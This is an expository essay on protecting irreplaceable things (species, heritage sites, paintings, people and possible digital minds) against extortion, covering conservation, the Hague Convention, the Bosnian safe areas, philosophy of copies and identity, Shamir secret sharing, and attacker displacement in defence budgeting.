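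Many animals also depend on microbes that are not preserved with their cells. A young koala gets the gut bacteria it needs to digest eucalyptus leaves by eating a special form of its mother's droppings. In 2018 a group of microbiologists proposed a vault for such microbes, and the Microbiota Vault project now stores samples in Zurich. An animal with the right bacteria and a foster mother still needs a habitat, so stored koala cells would do little to reduce the owners' exposure if an extortionist threatened to burn the last eucalyptus forest.

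### One large nature reserve or several small ones

Nature reserves protect animals, their behaviour and their habitat together. Conservationists have to decide how many populations of a species to keep and how large each should be. The Javan rhino has only one population, in a national park at the western tip of Java, close to the volcano Krakatoa. In 2024 Indonesian police said that poachers might have killed 26 rhinos there over several years, about a third of the official count.

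Suppose rangers can look after 1,000 animals, and a population of that size has a 2 percent chance of dying out within 50 years. If the animals are split among four reserves of 250, each population is more likely to die out, because a harsh winter or a run of male births does more harm to a small group. If each has a 20 percent chance of dying out, and these extinctions are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. Splitting the animals up lowers the risk of losing them all as long as the risk to each small population is below about 38 percent, since 0.38⁴ is about 2 percent.

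Managers can also restock an empty reserve from the others. If a population lasts 50 years on average before dying out and restocking takes 5 years, the reserve is occupied 50/55, or 91 percent, of the time. If restocking takes 20 years, this falls to 71 percent.

Inbreeding is the main argument against small populations. An isolated group of N breeding animals loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety in each generation, so after 50 generations a group of 1,000 keeps 98 percent of its original variety and a group of 50 keeps 61 percent. Managers can make up for much of this loss by moving an animal or two between the groups in each generation. However, this may spread disease, which makes the populations less independent than assumed in the calculation.

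Ecologists have argued since the 1970s over whether one large reserve or several small ones protect more species. The number of species in an area rises roughly with the fourth root of its size, so a reserve half as large has about 84 percent as many. In 1975 Jared Diamond recommended large reserves, partly for this reason. Daniel Simberloff and Lawrence Abele replied a year later that two half-sized reserves can have more species between them than one large reserve. If the large reserve would have 100 species, each half-sized one would have about 84, and the pair would have more in total if they shared fewer than 68.

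The evidence is still mixed on whether several small reserves hold more species than a few large ones. In a 2020 review, Lenore Fahrig found that several small patches usually contained more species than a few large ones of the same total area. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Thiago Gonçalves-Souza and colleagues compared fragmented and continuous landscapes in 37 datasets and found about 12 percent fewer species in the fragmented ones. Part of the disagreement is about which species matter. Small patches suit common species that tolerate disturbance, while tigers and many forest birds need large areas of undisturbed habitat. If disturbance reaches 1 km in from the border, a square reserve of 10 by 10 km has 64 square kilometres of undisturbed interior, while four reserves of 5 by 5 km have 36 in total.

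Splitting one reserve into four can double the border to guard, for example from 40 km to 80 km. This makes hardening more expensive, which matters most when the danger comes from people. In July 2007 gunmen in Virunga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, shot several members of a family of mountain gorillas and left the bodies behind, although poachers would usually have taken parts to sell. Investigators suspected traffickers who cut down the park's trees for charcoal and wanted to intimidate the rangers. If they were right, the gorillas were hostages, and the traffickers wanted the forest left unguarded. Because Uganda had a second population, the traffickers could not threaten all mountain gorillas, but this did not protect the Virunga families or the rangers who had spent years with them.

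An ecosystem is much harder to duplicate than a species, which can live in several places. The most ambitious attempt was Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex of just over a hectare in Arizona that contained a small rainforest, a savannah and an ocean. Eight people lived in it from 1991 to 1993. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 percent of the air before managers pumped in more. All the pollinating insects died, along with most of the vertebrate species. This happened even though the project cost roughly 150 million dollars and its designers could choose every species in it.

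Larger ecosystems include migrations that no enclosure could contain. In July 2026 UNESCO's World Heritage Committee put South Sudan's Boma-Badingilo landscape, home to the largest known migration of land mammals, on its danger list. Poaching, wildlife trafficking, new infrastructure and insecurity threaten it, according to allAfrica's *Conflict and Crisis Put Six World Heritage Sites At Risk* (2026). Guards can reduce poaching there, but insecurity hampers their work.

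### Cultural sites under the Hague Convention

Governments have tried to protect monuments by agreeing in advance not to attack them. Under the 1954 Hague Convention, armies must respect cultural property unless military necessity imperatively requires otherwise. The Convention also created a stricter status, special protection, for a limited number of monuments and storage refuges. To qualify, a site had to be an adequate distance from important military targets and large industrial centres, which excluded most monuments in cities. Few governments registered any sites. The register includes Vatican City, some archaeological sites in Mexico and a handful of refuges, among them the Barbarastollen, where Germany stores its microfilm.

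The Second Protocol of 1999 introduced enhanced protection, which has no distance requirement. A site must be of the greatest importance to humanity, its own country must protect it by law, and nobody may use it for military purposes. A committee of 12 states decides which sites qualify, and it can list a site provisionally in an emergency. A site loses its immunity if its use makes it a military objective. An enemy may then attack it if there is no other feasible way to end that use, normally on orders from the highest operational level of command and after a warning. ICOMOS Lebanon (2026), the national branch of the conservation body, therefore overstates the protection by calling it absolute.

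The list has grown from fewer than 20 entries before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to more than 100, and Lebanon has the most. A UNESCO official said in UN Geneva's *World Heritage protection during the war in the Middle East* that the committee had listed 34 Lebanese sites in 2024 and provisionally added 39 on 1 April 2026, a month after a new war between Israel and Hezbollah began.

On 13 April, Israeli forces demolished the shrine and minaret at the citadel of Chamaa, according to *UNESCO and Lebanon Condemn Israeli Attacks on Heritage Sites* (Fan, 2026). Officials had put up a Blue Shield, the emblem of the Hague Convention. A photograph accompanying ICOMOS Lebanon's *A Protected Site, Unprotected Reality* (2026) shows it in front of the citadel's wall. By 9 June, UNESCO had also confirmed damage to the ancient city of Tyre and to Beaufort Castle, a Crusader fortress that Israeli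 troops captured on 31 May. In August, *Lebanese officials highlight cultural sites at risk from Israeli attacks* (The National, 2026) showed the ground near Beaufort after Israeli forces had set off a series of explosions.

*International organisations and Lebanese culture ministry issue warnings* (Ditmars, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of Beaufort. The Israeli military said Hezbollah had fired about 400 missiles from the area and built a large underground base in the ridge. Lebanon's antiquities directorate replied that the tunnels in the published maps and videos were far from the castle. The legality of an attack could depend on which account is right, and no court could decide that while the fighting continued. Neither Israel nor Russia has joined the Second Protocol, although both are bound by the 1954 Convention.

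Dozens of Lebanon's listed sites had no confirmed damage in June, but this is weak evidence that listing works, since many of them were far from the fighting. There is better evidence that attacks on protected sites can be punished. Yugoslav forces shelled the old town of Dubrovnik in December 1991, although Blue Shield flags were flying there, and a UN tribunal later imprisoned two of their commanders. In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years for directing the destruction of mausoleums in Timbuktu. Both punishments came years after the damage and required a government or an international force to hand the defendants over.

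### Safe areas for people

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 provide for hospital and safety zones to shelter the wounded, the sick, the elderly, young children and their mothers. Warring sides can also agree on neutralized zones near the fighting for the wounded and for civilians taking no part in the war. Additional Protocol I of 1977 added demilitarized zones, which both sides agree to keep free of soldiers and mobile weapons, so an enemy gains little military advantage from attacking one. If one side seriously breaks the agreement, the other no longer has to observe it.

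Safe areas have worked when both sides wanted them. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina accepted a neutral area of sea north of the islands for hospital ships. Both had wounded to evacuate, so each would have suffered if the other had stopped respecting the area.

The "safe areas" in Bosnia had neither a reliable agreement behind them nor enough troops. In April 1993 the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica a safe area. The town was full of Bosnian Muslim refugees and surrounded by Bosnian Serb forces. The Council added five more safe areas in May. Commanders estimated they needed about 34,000 more soldiers to deter attacks on the safe areas, but the Council approved 7,600. A local agreement to demilitarize Srebrenica also failed. Bosnian government soldiers there kept some of their weapons and raided nearby Serb villages, and the Serb forces stayed around the town and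 restricted its supplies. A few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers had to protect about 40,000 people crowded into the enclave.

In May 1995, after Serb forces ignored an order to stop using heavy weapons around Sarajevo, NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot near the Serb headquarters. The Serbs responded by shelling safe areas and seizing nearly 400 peacekeepers, some of whom they chained to likely targets. The bombing stopped, and the last captives went free in mid-June. UN officials denied that they had promised to end air strikes in return, but commanders were much more reluctant to request them afterwards. The peacekeepers were meant to protect people held hostage, but they were vulnerable to capture themselves because the UN had scattered them in small groups across Serb-held territory.

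Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on 6 July and captured Dutch soldiers as they overran the observation posts. On 11 July two Dutch aircraft bombed the advancing troops. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the refugees, and the Dutch defence minister asked for the air attacks to stop. The town fell that day, and over the following days Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys. Giving in did not protect the people in the safe area, though the Serbs might have killed the prisoners if the demand had been refused, and nobody can say whether more bombing would have saved the town.

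A legal boundary protects people or monuments only when the penalty for crossing it is likely and severe enough to outweigh the attacker's gain. A growth maximizer would care about losing trade or territory but not about disgrace, so only material penalties could deter it. Some attackers gain from the breach itself. Al-Mahdi's group began smashing the mausoleums in Timbuktu two days after UNESCO put the city on its danger list, and a spokesman reportedly described the destruction as a response to the listing.

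Later in 1995 Western governments made the threat of force in Bosnia believable. After Srebrenica fell, they warned that an attack on Goražde, another of the safe areas, would bring a much larger air campaign. The British peacekeepers there left at the end of August, so the Serbs could no longer seize them. On 28 August a mortar shell killed 43 people at a Sarajevo market, and NATO began bombing within two days. It continued, with a pause, until the Serbs agreed in mid-September to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city. The Serbs shot down a French plane and captured its two airmen, but the bombing continued, and Goražde never fell.

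## What cannot be copied or moved

The people of Goražde depended on NATO's bombers because people cannot be copied and, with Serb forces around the town, few of them could leave. Owners of files or seeds have easier options. The kinds of protection that can work for a fragile good depend partly on whether a perfect copy would keep what people value in it, whether people can move or hide it, and whether anyone can make it suffer.

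| Fragile good | Does a perfect copy keep the value? | Can people move or hide it? | Can anyone make it suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seed variety | Almost all of it | Yes | No |
| Painting | Only a small part | Yes | No |
| Holy site | The building's, perhaps, but not the ground's | No | No, though its worshippers can suffer |
| Old forest | Some of it, after centuries | No | No, though its animals can suffer |
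| Language community | No, although recordings keep much of the language | Yes, in large enough groups | Yes |
| Person | Philosophers disagree | Yes | Yes |

Texts and seeds are the easiest to protect. The philosopher Katalin Farkas (2023) argued in a talk on virtual worlds that digital objects are by nature replaceable, while people are a central example of things that are not. A seed variety is nearly as replaceable as a text, because a breeder does not mind which particular seeds carry it.

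A language community is harder to protect than its language. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, died in Alaska in 2008. The linguist Michael Krauss had already compiled an Eyak dictionary and recorded stories, so people can still learn the language, but no child grows up speaking it. Moving speakers out of danger can also end the community if it separates them. A thousand speakers can settle in ten towns and still raise children among other speakers, but probably not if each family settles in a different city.

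### Why an equal substitute may not be enough

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. For example, a city might be able to get a slightly better statue only by melting down a fine one it already owns. Cohen's bias favours keeping the old statue, though someone who cares only about how much beauty the city contains should make the exchange. He thought people could value a thing as the particular thing it is, not merely for the amount of value in it, and could also value it for its special relation to them. His third and briefest point was that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to reshape everything. The bias is not absolute, according to *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, so a much better statue might still justify the exchange.

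A bias toward keeping a particular thing over an equally good replacement increases exposure to extortion. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to its owner, who could buy an equally good one for 10. If an extortionist burns the painting, an owner who cares only about having a good painting loses 10, while one who cares about that particular painting may lose nearly all of the 100.

Critics say attachment to the original is only sentiment. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2008) grants that nobody would wish for better relationships with completely different people, but takes this to show that love distorts preferences, often for the better. It objects that Cohen turns the distortion into a principle. Cohen himself called conservatism "an expensive taste", because it means giving up value to keep valuable things. If the critics are right, owners could protect themselves without spending anything,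 by no longer minding whether they have the original.

*Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, by the philosopher Christopher Grau, discusses the owners of a dog called Missy, who paid for a 2.3-million-dollar project to clone her. Some people called them too sentimental, but Grau thinks they were not sentimental enough. He argues that if their love could move so easily to another dog with the same coat and temperament, they had loved those qualities and not Missy. He also imagines a close friend leaving forever for another planet while an exact duplicate takes over her job and friendships. Most people would feel that they had lost something, even though the duplicate has every quality the friend had.

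Plato and Pascal thought that love must be for a person's qualities, since there seems to be nothing else to love. Pascal pointed out that a man who loves a woman for her beauty will stop if smallpox destroys it. Grau replies that a person is an individual who has qualities, not a bundle of qualities or something bare hidden behind them. It is still puzzling why anyone should prefer one individual to an exact duplicate, since any reason for loving one applies equally to the other. Grau answers that attachment is partly unreasoned without being irrational. This defends people who are attached to particular things, but it does not show that everyone should be. The defence is enough for extortion, because a threat works on anyone who cares, whether or not they can justify it.

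Another objection is that the reason to preserve existing things is really the value of their history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that value maximisers can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a kind of value. A new statue would then be worth less than it looks because it lacks the old one's past. Sass allows that people may still feel a stronger reason to preserve the original. Exposure to extortion is much the same under both explanations, since a copyist cannot supply the history either.

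Cohen argued that people who happily swap a statue for a better one treat it as a mere container for beauty. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) agrees that we should care about valuable things and not just the value in them, but doubts that this makes every swap wrong. If you lost one of Princess Diana's dresses but gained another of hers, it is not obvious that you would have much to regret. Cohen's principle also seems to give people a reason to preserve sandcastles forever. And if someone found a forged version of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, the principle would give them a reason to keep the forgery but none to recover the original.

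The philosopher Samuel Scheffler ties the reason to preserve a thing to the people who value it, so only those attached to it have this reason. Nebel thinks this avoids several of the problems. He would himself limit the bias to valuable things whose lives can go well or badly. That clearly covers people and animals, but it is much less clear that anything can be good or bad for a painting.

Scheffler's version is the most useful for thinking about threats, because exposure to extortion also depends on who is attached to the thing. Grau's example of Jimi Hendrix's guitars shows how much it matters what exactly a person is attached to. A fan who values any guitar that Hendrix played would accept one in place of another, so a museum could protect most of what this fan values by spreading the guitars over several cities. This would not help a fan who values only the guitar from Woodstock, because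 none of the others could replace it.

### Restored landscapes

Robert Elliot makes a similar argument about places in *Faking Nature*, which begins with a company that wants to mine sand dunes and promises to restore them afterwards. He calls the claim that restoration brings back the full value "the restoration thesis". Its defenders can argue that restored dunes exactly like the old ones must be equally valuable.

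Elliot replies that this ignores where things come from. He imagines a council engineer who must destroy a fragile sculpture in Elliot's garden to lay a sewer, and who offers a replica that no expert could tell apart from the original. Elliot would not accept the replica as full compensation. He also imagines getting a Vermeer for his birthday and then learning that it is a perfect replica of one that no longer exists. If he owned a real Vermeer and someone secretly swapped it for a replica, he would have lost something without knowing it.

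Elliot thinks people value wild places partly because their natural past is unbroken. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, and thought less of it when he learned that somebody had planted it to replace a forest that had burned. Guarding a forest does not spoil it in this way, because even if the park boundary is artificial, the trees inside it are still continuous with the old forest. By Elliot's account, firebreaks and rangers preserve a continuity that replanting cannot restore.

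He claims only that the loss of natural origin is one consideration, which others may outweigh, and he accepts that a restored forest is still far better than a plastic one. Andrew Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with art forgery and thinks that different kinds of restoration need separate moral treatment. Light's distinction seems right for extortion. A mining company that promises to replant is using the promise to justify the damage, but villagers who replant after an arsonist has burned their forest are not faking anything. They may recover much of what they loved, such as shade, birdsong and a place to walk, although most will not live to see large trees.

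### Protecting paintings, holy sites and forests

Owners of a painting can still hide it. During the Second World War, the National Gallery in London moved its pictures to a slate quarry in Wales to protect them from bombing. From 1942 it brought back one picture a month for Londoners to see, which exposed only one at a time. Hiding works as well for a painting as for a file, but the public cannot see the painting while the danger lasts. A museum that expected threats to last for decades would have to decide whether a picture that nobody sees is worth protecting.

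Holy sites cannot move, but the ground can be hard to destroy. In 1009, workers acting for the Fatimid caliph al-Hakim tore down the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem and hacked away most of the rock tomb in which Christians believe Jesus lay. By the middle of the century, builders paid by the Byzantine emperor had put up a new church. Pilgrims still visit the site because its value did not depend mainly on the walls. An extortionist could get more from worshippers by occupying the ground and shutting them out than by destroying the building. A survey or replica would not help against that, so worshippers depend on whoever controls the land for protection.

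Old forests cannot be moved and do not recover within a lifetime, so their owners have to prevent damage. Wildfires in 2020 and 2021 killed an estimated 13 to 19 percent of the world's large giant sequoias, which grow naturally only in California. In September 2021, firefighters wrapped the base of the General Sherman tree, which is over 2,000 years old, in fire-resistant foil. Park staff gave much of the credit for its survival to decades of small deliberate fires that had cleared away dead wood. This clearing would also limit the damage an arsonist could do. The sequoias grow in dozens of separate groves, so one fire cannot kill them all, but a long drought makes every grove more flammable at the same time.

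### Whether a copy of a person would be enough

A backup of a person would have to satisfy both that person and everyone who loves them. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* illustrates the family's side with a case in which Ada's parents can exchange her for another child, Eva, who has all the qualities they value in Ada. Hardly any parents would accept, and a kidnapper would not weaken the threat much by offering them such a child in place of their own.

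A grieving family might feel differently once their child was dead and a duplicate had arrived. Milligan argues in *The Duplication of Love* that someone could have reasons to come to love a duplicate, but that these would differ from the reasons for loving the original, and the love would take time to grow. The duplicate would then comfort the family without undoing their loss.

The threatened person might be easier to reassure, depending on what survival requires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a scanner on Earth that records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his body. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where a machine builds a replica from new matter. The replica remembers entering the scanner and feels as if he has just travelled. In a second version of the story, an improved scanner leaves Parfit alive but damages his heart,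 so he will die within days. He can talk to his replica, who promises to look after his family and finish his book.

Someone with a backup who faces a gunman is in the same position as the man with the damaged heart. He knows that he is about to die and that a person exactly like him will carry on. Most people would find little comfort in the copy's survival.

Parfit argued that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, with both patients waking up with his memories and character. They cannot both be Parfit, since they are two people. But if only one transplant had worked, most people would say that he had survived, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. He concluded that what matters is having the right connections of memory, intention and character with somebody in the future, which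 a replica has, rather than being the same person. He also considered a man with a damaged heart who will die a few days after being copied, and whose replica will not remember those days. Parfit compared this to the effect of certain sleeping pills, which erase memories of the last half hour before sleep. People who take such a pill do not think that they are about to die.

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams gave a reason to doubt that a person could survive as a replica. A captor tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after replacing your memories with someone else's. Most people would still be terrified. If that fear is reasonable, people care about what happens to their body and brain even after all the psychological connections have gone. On such a view, the replica on Mars is someone else, however similar, and the man on Earth dies.

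In a large 2020 survey of philosophers, about 40 percent said that a person who entered a teletransporter of this kind would die, and about 35 percent said that the person would survive. A victim who gave Parfit's view a 35 percent chance of being right, and otherwise thought a copy worthless, might set u, the share of the loss that cannot be restored, at 0.65. An exposure of 400 would then fall to 260. Treating a philosophical doubt like a gamble is questionable, but on these numbers even a perfect backup would leave most of the exposure in place for someone this uncertain.

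In *The Value of a Life*, McGinn imagines a million exact duplicates of you living around the universe, any of whom could take over your work and perhaps your marriage without anyone noticing. He asks whether your value to yourself also depends on being the only one. For most people it probably doesn't, since they would not give themselves up to a kidnapper more readily after learning about the duplicates.

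A backup also goes out of date. Even if Parfit is right, someone killed ten years after a scan loses the memories and friendships of those ten years, and the restored person has never met any child they had in that time.

### Storing people and reviving them

Storage could avoid the problem of copies if the same person came back. Christiano's last resort, in which people go into storage while their AI deals with rivals, would in effect evacuate them to a later time. Few would welcome this, because stored people would miss years with anyone who stayed awake, could not supervise the AI acting for them or change its instructions, and would depend completely on their guardians. An enemy who found the store could also threaten everyone in it at once.

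A few companies preserve people after legal death in the hope that later technology will revive them, but nobody has revived a whole human or any other mammal from such storage. There are two main methods. Vitrification replaces much of the water in the tissue with chemicals so that the tissue cools into a glass instead of forming ice, which tears cells apart. Chemical fixation uses compounds such as glutaraldehyde to lock the proteins in place. It preserves fine structure very well, but it kills the cells in a way nobody knows how to reverse.

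Vitrification, which cools tissue into a glassy state, has made some progress. In a 2025 preprint, Alexander German and colleagues at Erlangen in Germany reported vitrifying and rewarming thin slices of adult mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The cells resumed electrical activity and could still strengthen their connections, a process that scientists think underlies learning. This is good evidence that cold storage need not destroy the cellular processes behind memory. But the slices were less than a millimetre thick, and a human brain is more than ten centimetres across. The protective chemicals are toxic and spread slowly, and large pieces of tissue tend to crack or form ice when they warm unevenly.

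Bringing someone back after fixation would require reading the structure of their brain and building a copy, perhaps on a computer. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a 2025 paper in *PLOS ONE*. About 70 percent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield a working emulation was about 40 percent, and the median date for the first human emulation was about 2125. These figures are rough because people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

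Scanning a human brain in enough detail to emulate it is also far beyond present equipment. In April 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections, after years of work by more than a hundred scientists. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Someone who thinks the replica on Mars is a different person will expect an emulation to be a different person too, however accurate the scan.

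For now, people have to rely on the kind of protection that shelters, filters and police provide. A stored body is easier to hide than a living one because it needs no food or company, but until revival works, storing a person ends their life.

### Threats to create suffering

The threats discussed so far were to destroy something that exists. But in Forethought's example, Alice threatens Bob, an animal lover, by saying she will mistreat animals, which could include animals he doesn't own, animals he has never met and animals that haven't been born yet. Bob has no fixed set of animals to protect, since Alice could breed more hens even if he bought and sheltered every one in the district.

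An extortionist who targets the owner of a Vermeer has to reach that painting, but Bob cares about any creature that can suffer, so Alice can use whichever is easiest to get. He can't hide all of them, and he can hardly hide his concern if he campaigns for animals in public.

The possible loss also has no natural limit, because Alice can threaten to breed and mistreat as many hens as her budget allows. If she threatened to kill an existing flock of 10,000 hens, Bob could lose at most those hens. If keeping one hen in misery for a year costs her 10 dollars, a million dollars would pay for 100,000 hens. Forethought notes that people already slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, so the cages, breeds and methods are cheap, and in many places much of the mistreatment would be legal.

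Bob can still reduce what the threat is worth. Much as the damage from a power cut depends on the time to repair it, the harm here is roughly

number of animals × days of suffering × how badly each suffers

Prolonged cruelty gives the authorities time to intervene, whereas someone can burn a painting in a minute. If inspectors find the farm and close it in 10 days instead of 100, the harm falls by nine tenths. Laws that let only licensed people keep large numbers of animals would make Alice's plan slower, more expensive and easier to detect. They would also make it riskier, because she would have to keep breaking the law on a large scale.

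These measures depend on a government that is able and willing to inspect Alice's property. Bob could put a painting in a vault by himself, but he can't close Alice's farm. If her country doesn't care about hens, or if she is a government herself, very little protection remains.

Human hostages fall between the two cases. A kidnapper can threaten a parent with their child's pain as well as the child's death, and guarding the child beforehand protects against both. Someone who cares about all children equally has the same problem as Bob. A state that takes responsibility for all its citizens is closer to Bob than to the parent, because an attacker who cannot reach one citizen can look for another.

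### Copies as additional hostages

Copying protects a thing against destruction because only one copy has to survive, but a single stolen copy of something that can suffer is enough to make a threat. Nobody can copy a human mind today, but Forethought expects that some people may eventually choose to upload themselves, continuing as computer programs, and that it will become possible to design other digital minds. A thief who stole such a mind could run as many copies as the available computers allowed and threaten to torment each one.

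Backing up a person does not remove the exposure to extortion, whichever side is right in the dispute over replicas. If Parfit is right, a copy of you is about as good as your own survival, which makes a backup reassuring. But you should then presumably fear the copy's pain much as you fear your own future pain, so a stolen backup would be a powerful hostage. If Williams is right, the copy is somebody else, so your backup does not save you. It also creates another person who can suffer, whom you and others may still be willing to pay to protect.

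An owner therefore has to balance the risk of losing every copy against the risk that a thief gets one. Let n be the number of copies, including the original, p the chance of losing each one and t the chance that a thief steals a usable version of each. If all these events are independent, the average loss is

L × pⁿ + H × (1 − (1 − t)ⁿ)

where L is the loss if no copy survives and H is the harm that a thief could do with one. The table uses p = 0.3, as in the earlier calculation for data backups, with t = 0.02 and L = 1,000.

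| Copies | Chance of losing all | Chance that a thief gets at least one | Average loss if H = 1,000 | Average loss if H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.0% | 320 | 500 |
| 2 | 9% | 4.0% | 130 | 486 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 86 | 615 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 86 | 784 |
| 10 | Almost none | 18.3% | 183 | 1,829 |

Three or four copies are best when torment is about as bad as death, but when it is ten times as bad, two copies are barely better than one, and every further copy does more harm than good. An ordinary company faces a mild version of this tradeoff when criminals threaten to publish its files.

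Cryptography can improve the balance between loss and theft. In 1979 Adi Shamir described a way to split a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file, into pieces so that a chosen number of them restores it and any fewer reveal nothing. Suppose the owner makes seven pieces, any three of which restore the key, stores them in seven places, and keeps enough copies of the encrypted file that losing it is not a concern. With the same chances of loss and theft for each piece, the owner loses the key 2.9 percent of the time, and a thief obtains it less than once in 3,000 times. The average loss is about 29 if H is 1,000 and 31 if it is 10,000. These figures assume that the pieces fail separately, but one careless administrator could cause several to fail together.

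Splitting a mind into pieces protects it only while it is not running. To think or talk, it has to be whole on some machine, and a thief who takes over that machine has the mind. The owner can limit the number of machines that run it, guard them heavily and have them shut down at the first sign of an intruder. The remaining protection is to make fewer such minds, or to build machines that can do the same work without being able to suffer, if anyone learns how to tell which machines can suffer.

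## How attackers and rivals respond to protection

Splitting a key into seven pieces or sending duplicate seeds to Svalbard changes the choices of anyone planning a threat. Most of the calculations so far treated the attacker's target and timing as fixed, but a real attacker may pick a less protected target or act before the owner finishes the protection. A rival may also mistake the protection for preparation to attack, and one with nothing to protect can grow faster while the owner pays for vaults and filters.

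### Switching to other targets

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied what hijackers did instead. They used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on each type of transnational terrorist attack, meaning an attack that involves people or places from more than one country. They modelled the number of attacks of each type from the numbers of every type in earlier quarters, because a rise in one type may go with a fall in another. They then estimated how much the number of attacks of each type changed after governments introduced each of six policies.

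After airports introduced metal detectors, there were fewer hijackings and fewer incidents involving diplomats, but more kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations. Fortifying American embassies reduced sieges but, in the long run, increased assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one. This switch may even have led to more deaths, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, as Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*. Hijackers also learned to get past the detectors, first with plastic guns and later with bottles of liquid that they claimed was flammable.

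The detectors probably did not cause all of the fall in hijackings. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute or return them. Airport detectors also do not obviously explain why diplomats became safer. A review summarised by Public Safety Canada found that detectors reduce hijackings and may displace attacks, but that there are hardly any high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism.

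Protecting some targets doesn't always displace attacks to others. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found that the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not push attacks from targets inside the United States to American targets abroad. Displacement depends largely on how good the attacker's next option is. Hijackers who want a ransom or the release of prisoners, for example, can get either by kidnapping instead. Protection can also change how much effort attackers make. In the model in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, extra defence can lead the attacker to put in more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success, or to put in less.

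Extortionists can switch targets, so the exposure of an owner with several fragile things depends mostly on the worst-protected one. Suppose a family would concede up to 400 to save a painting, 350 to save a farm and 300 to save a horse. If a vault cuts the amount they would concede for the painting to 40, an extortionist will threaten the farm instead and can still get up to 350.

### Dividing a defence budget

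A defender with a fixed budget usually has to spend it before the attacker chooses where to strike. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) that the defender should make the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible, even when the two sides value the targets differently. If several sites are then equally attractive to the attacker, the attacker strikes the one that harms the defender least.

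Suppose a terrorist group would gain 100 from destroying a famous museum and 60 from destroying a village, while the government would lose 100 if the museum were destroyed and 500 if the village were. An attack on an unprotected site always succeeds, and each unit of spending at a site lowers the chance of success there by one percentage point. The government has 60 units to spend.

| Spending on museum and village | Group's average gain at the museum | Group's average gain at the village | Site attacked | Government's average loss |
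|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100 | 60 | Museum | 100 |
| 60 and 0 | 40 | 60 | Village | 500 |
| 30 and 30 | 70 | 42 | Museum | 70 |
| 37.5 and 22.5 | 62.5 | 46.5 | Museum | 62.5 |
| 47.5 and 12.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | Museum | 52.5 |

The government does best by first spending 40 units on the museum, which makes it no more attractive to the group than the village. It then divides the other 20 so that both sites become less attractive at the same rate. This leaves the group indifferent between them, but the government could make it choose the museum by moving a tiny amount of money to the village, so the museum is the site attacked.

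Spending everything on the museum is five times worse for the government than spending nothing. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, argues more generally that a site can be too secure, because protecting it pushes the attacker towards something the defender values more. A defender who cannot improve the weaker site may do better to throw the money away than to strengthen the stronger one further.

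If the danger were an accidental fire, equally likely at either site, each unit spent on the village would save five times as much as a unit spent on the museum, so all 60 should go to the village. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) also finds that a planner should concentrate money where it has the greatest effect when the danger is chance, but spread it to reduce damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an opponent. Neither plan matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

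Extortion removes the advantage the government had in the table. The group there attacked the museum because it cared about fame, whereas the government cared about villagers. An extortionist wants a concession, and the government would concede most for the village. If the extortionist is certain to carry out the threat, the government's exposure starts at 500 for the village and 100 for the museum. All 60 units should go to the village, which lowers its exposure to 200. This remains above the museum's 100, so the extortionist will still threaten the village.

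Protection is much harder when there are many targets. Sixty units spread over a hundred equally valuable villages lower each one's risk by 0.6 of a percentage point. Bier finds that as the number of similar targets grows, a central defender should eventually protect none of them individually. The money is better spent on measures that cover every site at once, such as border defence and intelligence. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes such measures in its framework. If 60 units of intelligence work cut an attack's chance of success by 20 percentage points everywhere, they would reduce risk more than site-by-site protection if there were more than three equally valuable villages.

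Governments can also go after the attackers, which protects every possible target. But Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that each threatened country is tempted to leave this work to the others, and that going after attackers can provoke revenge. After American aircraft flying from British bases bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months and returned to their earlier average within a year or so.

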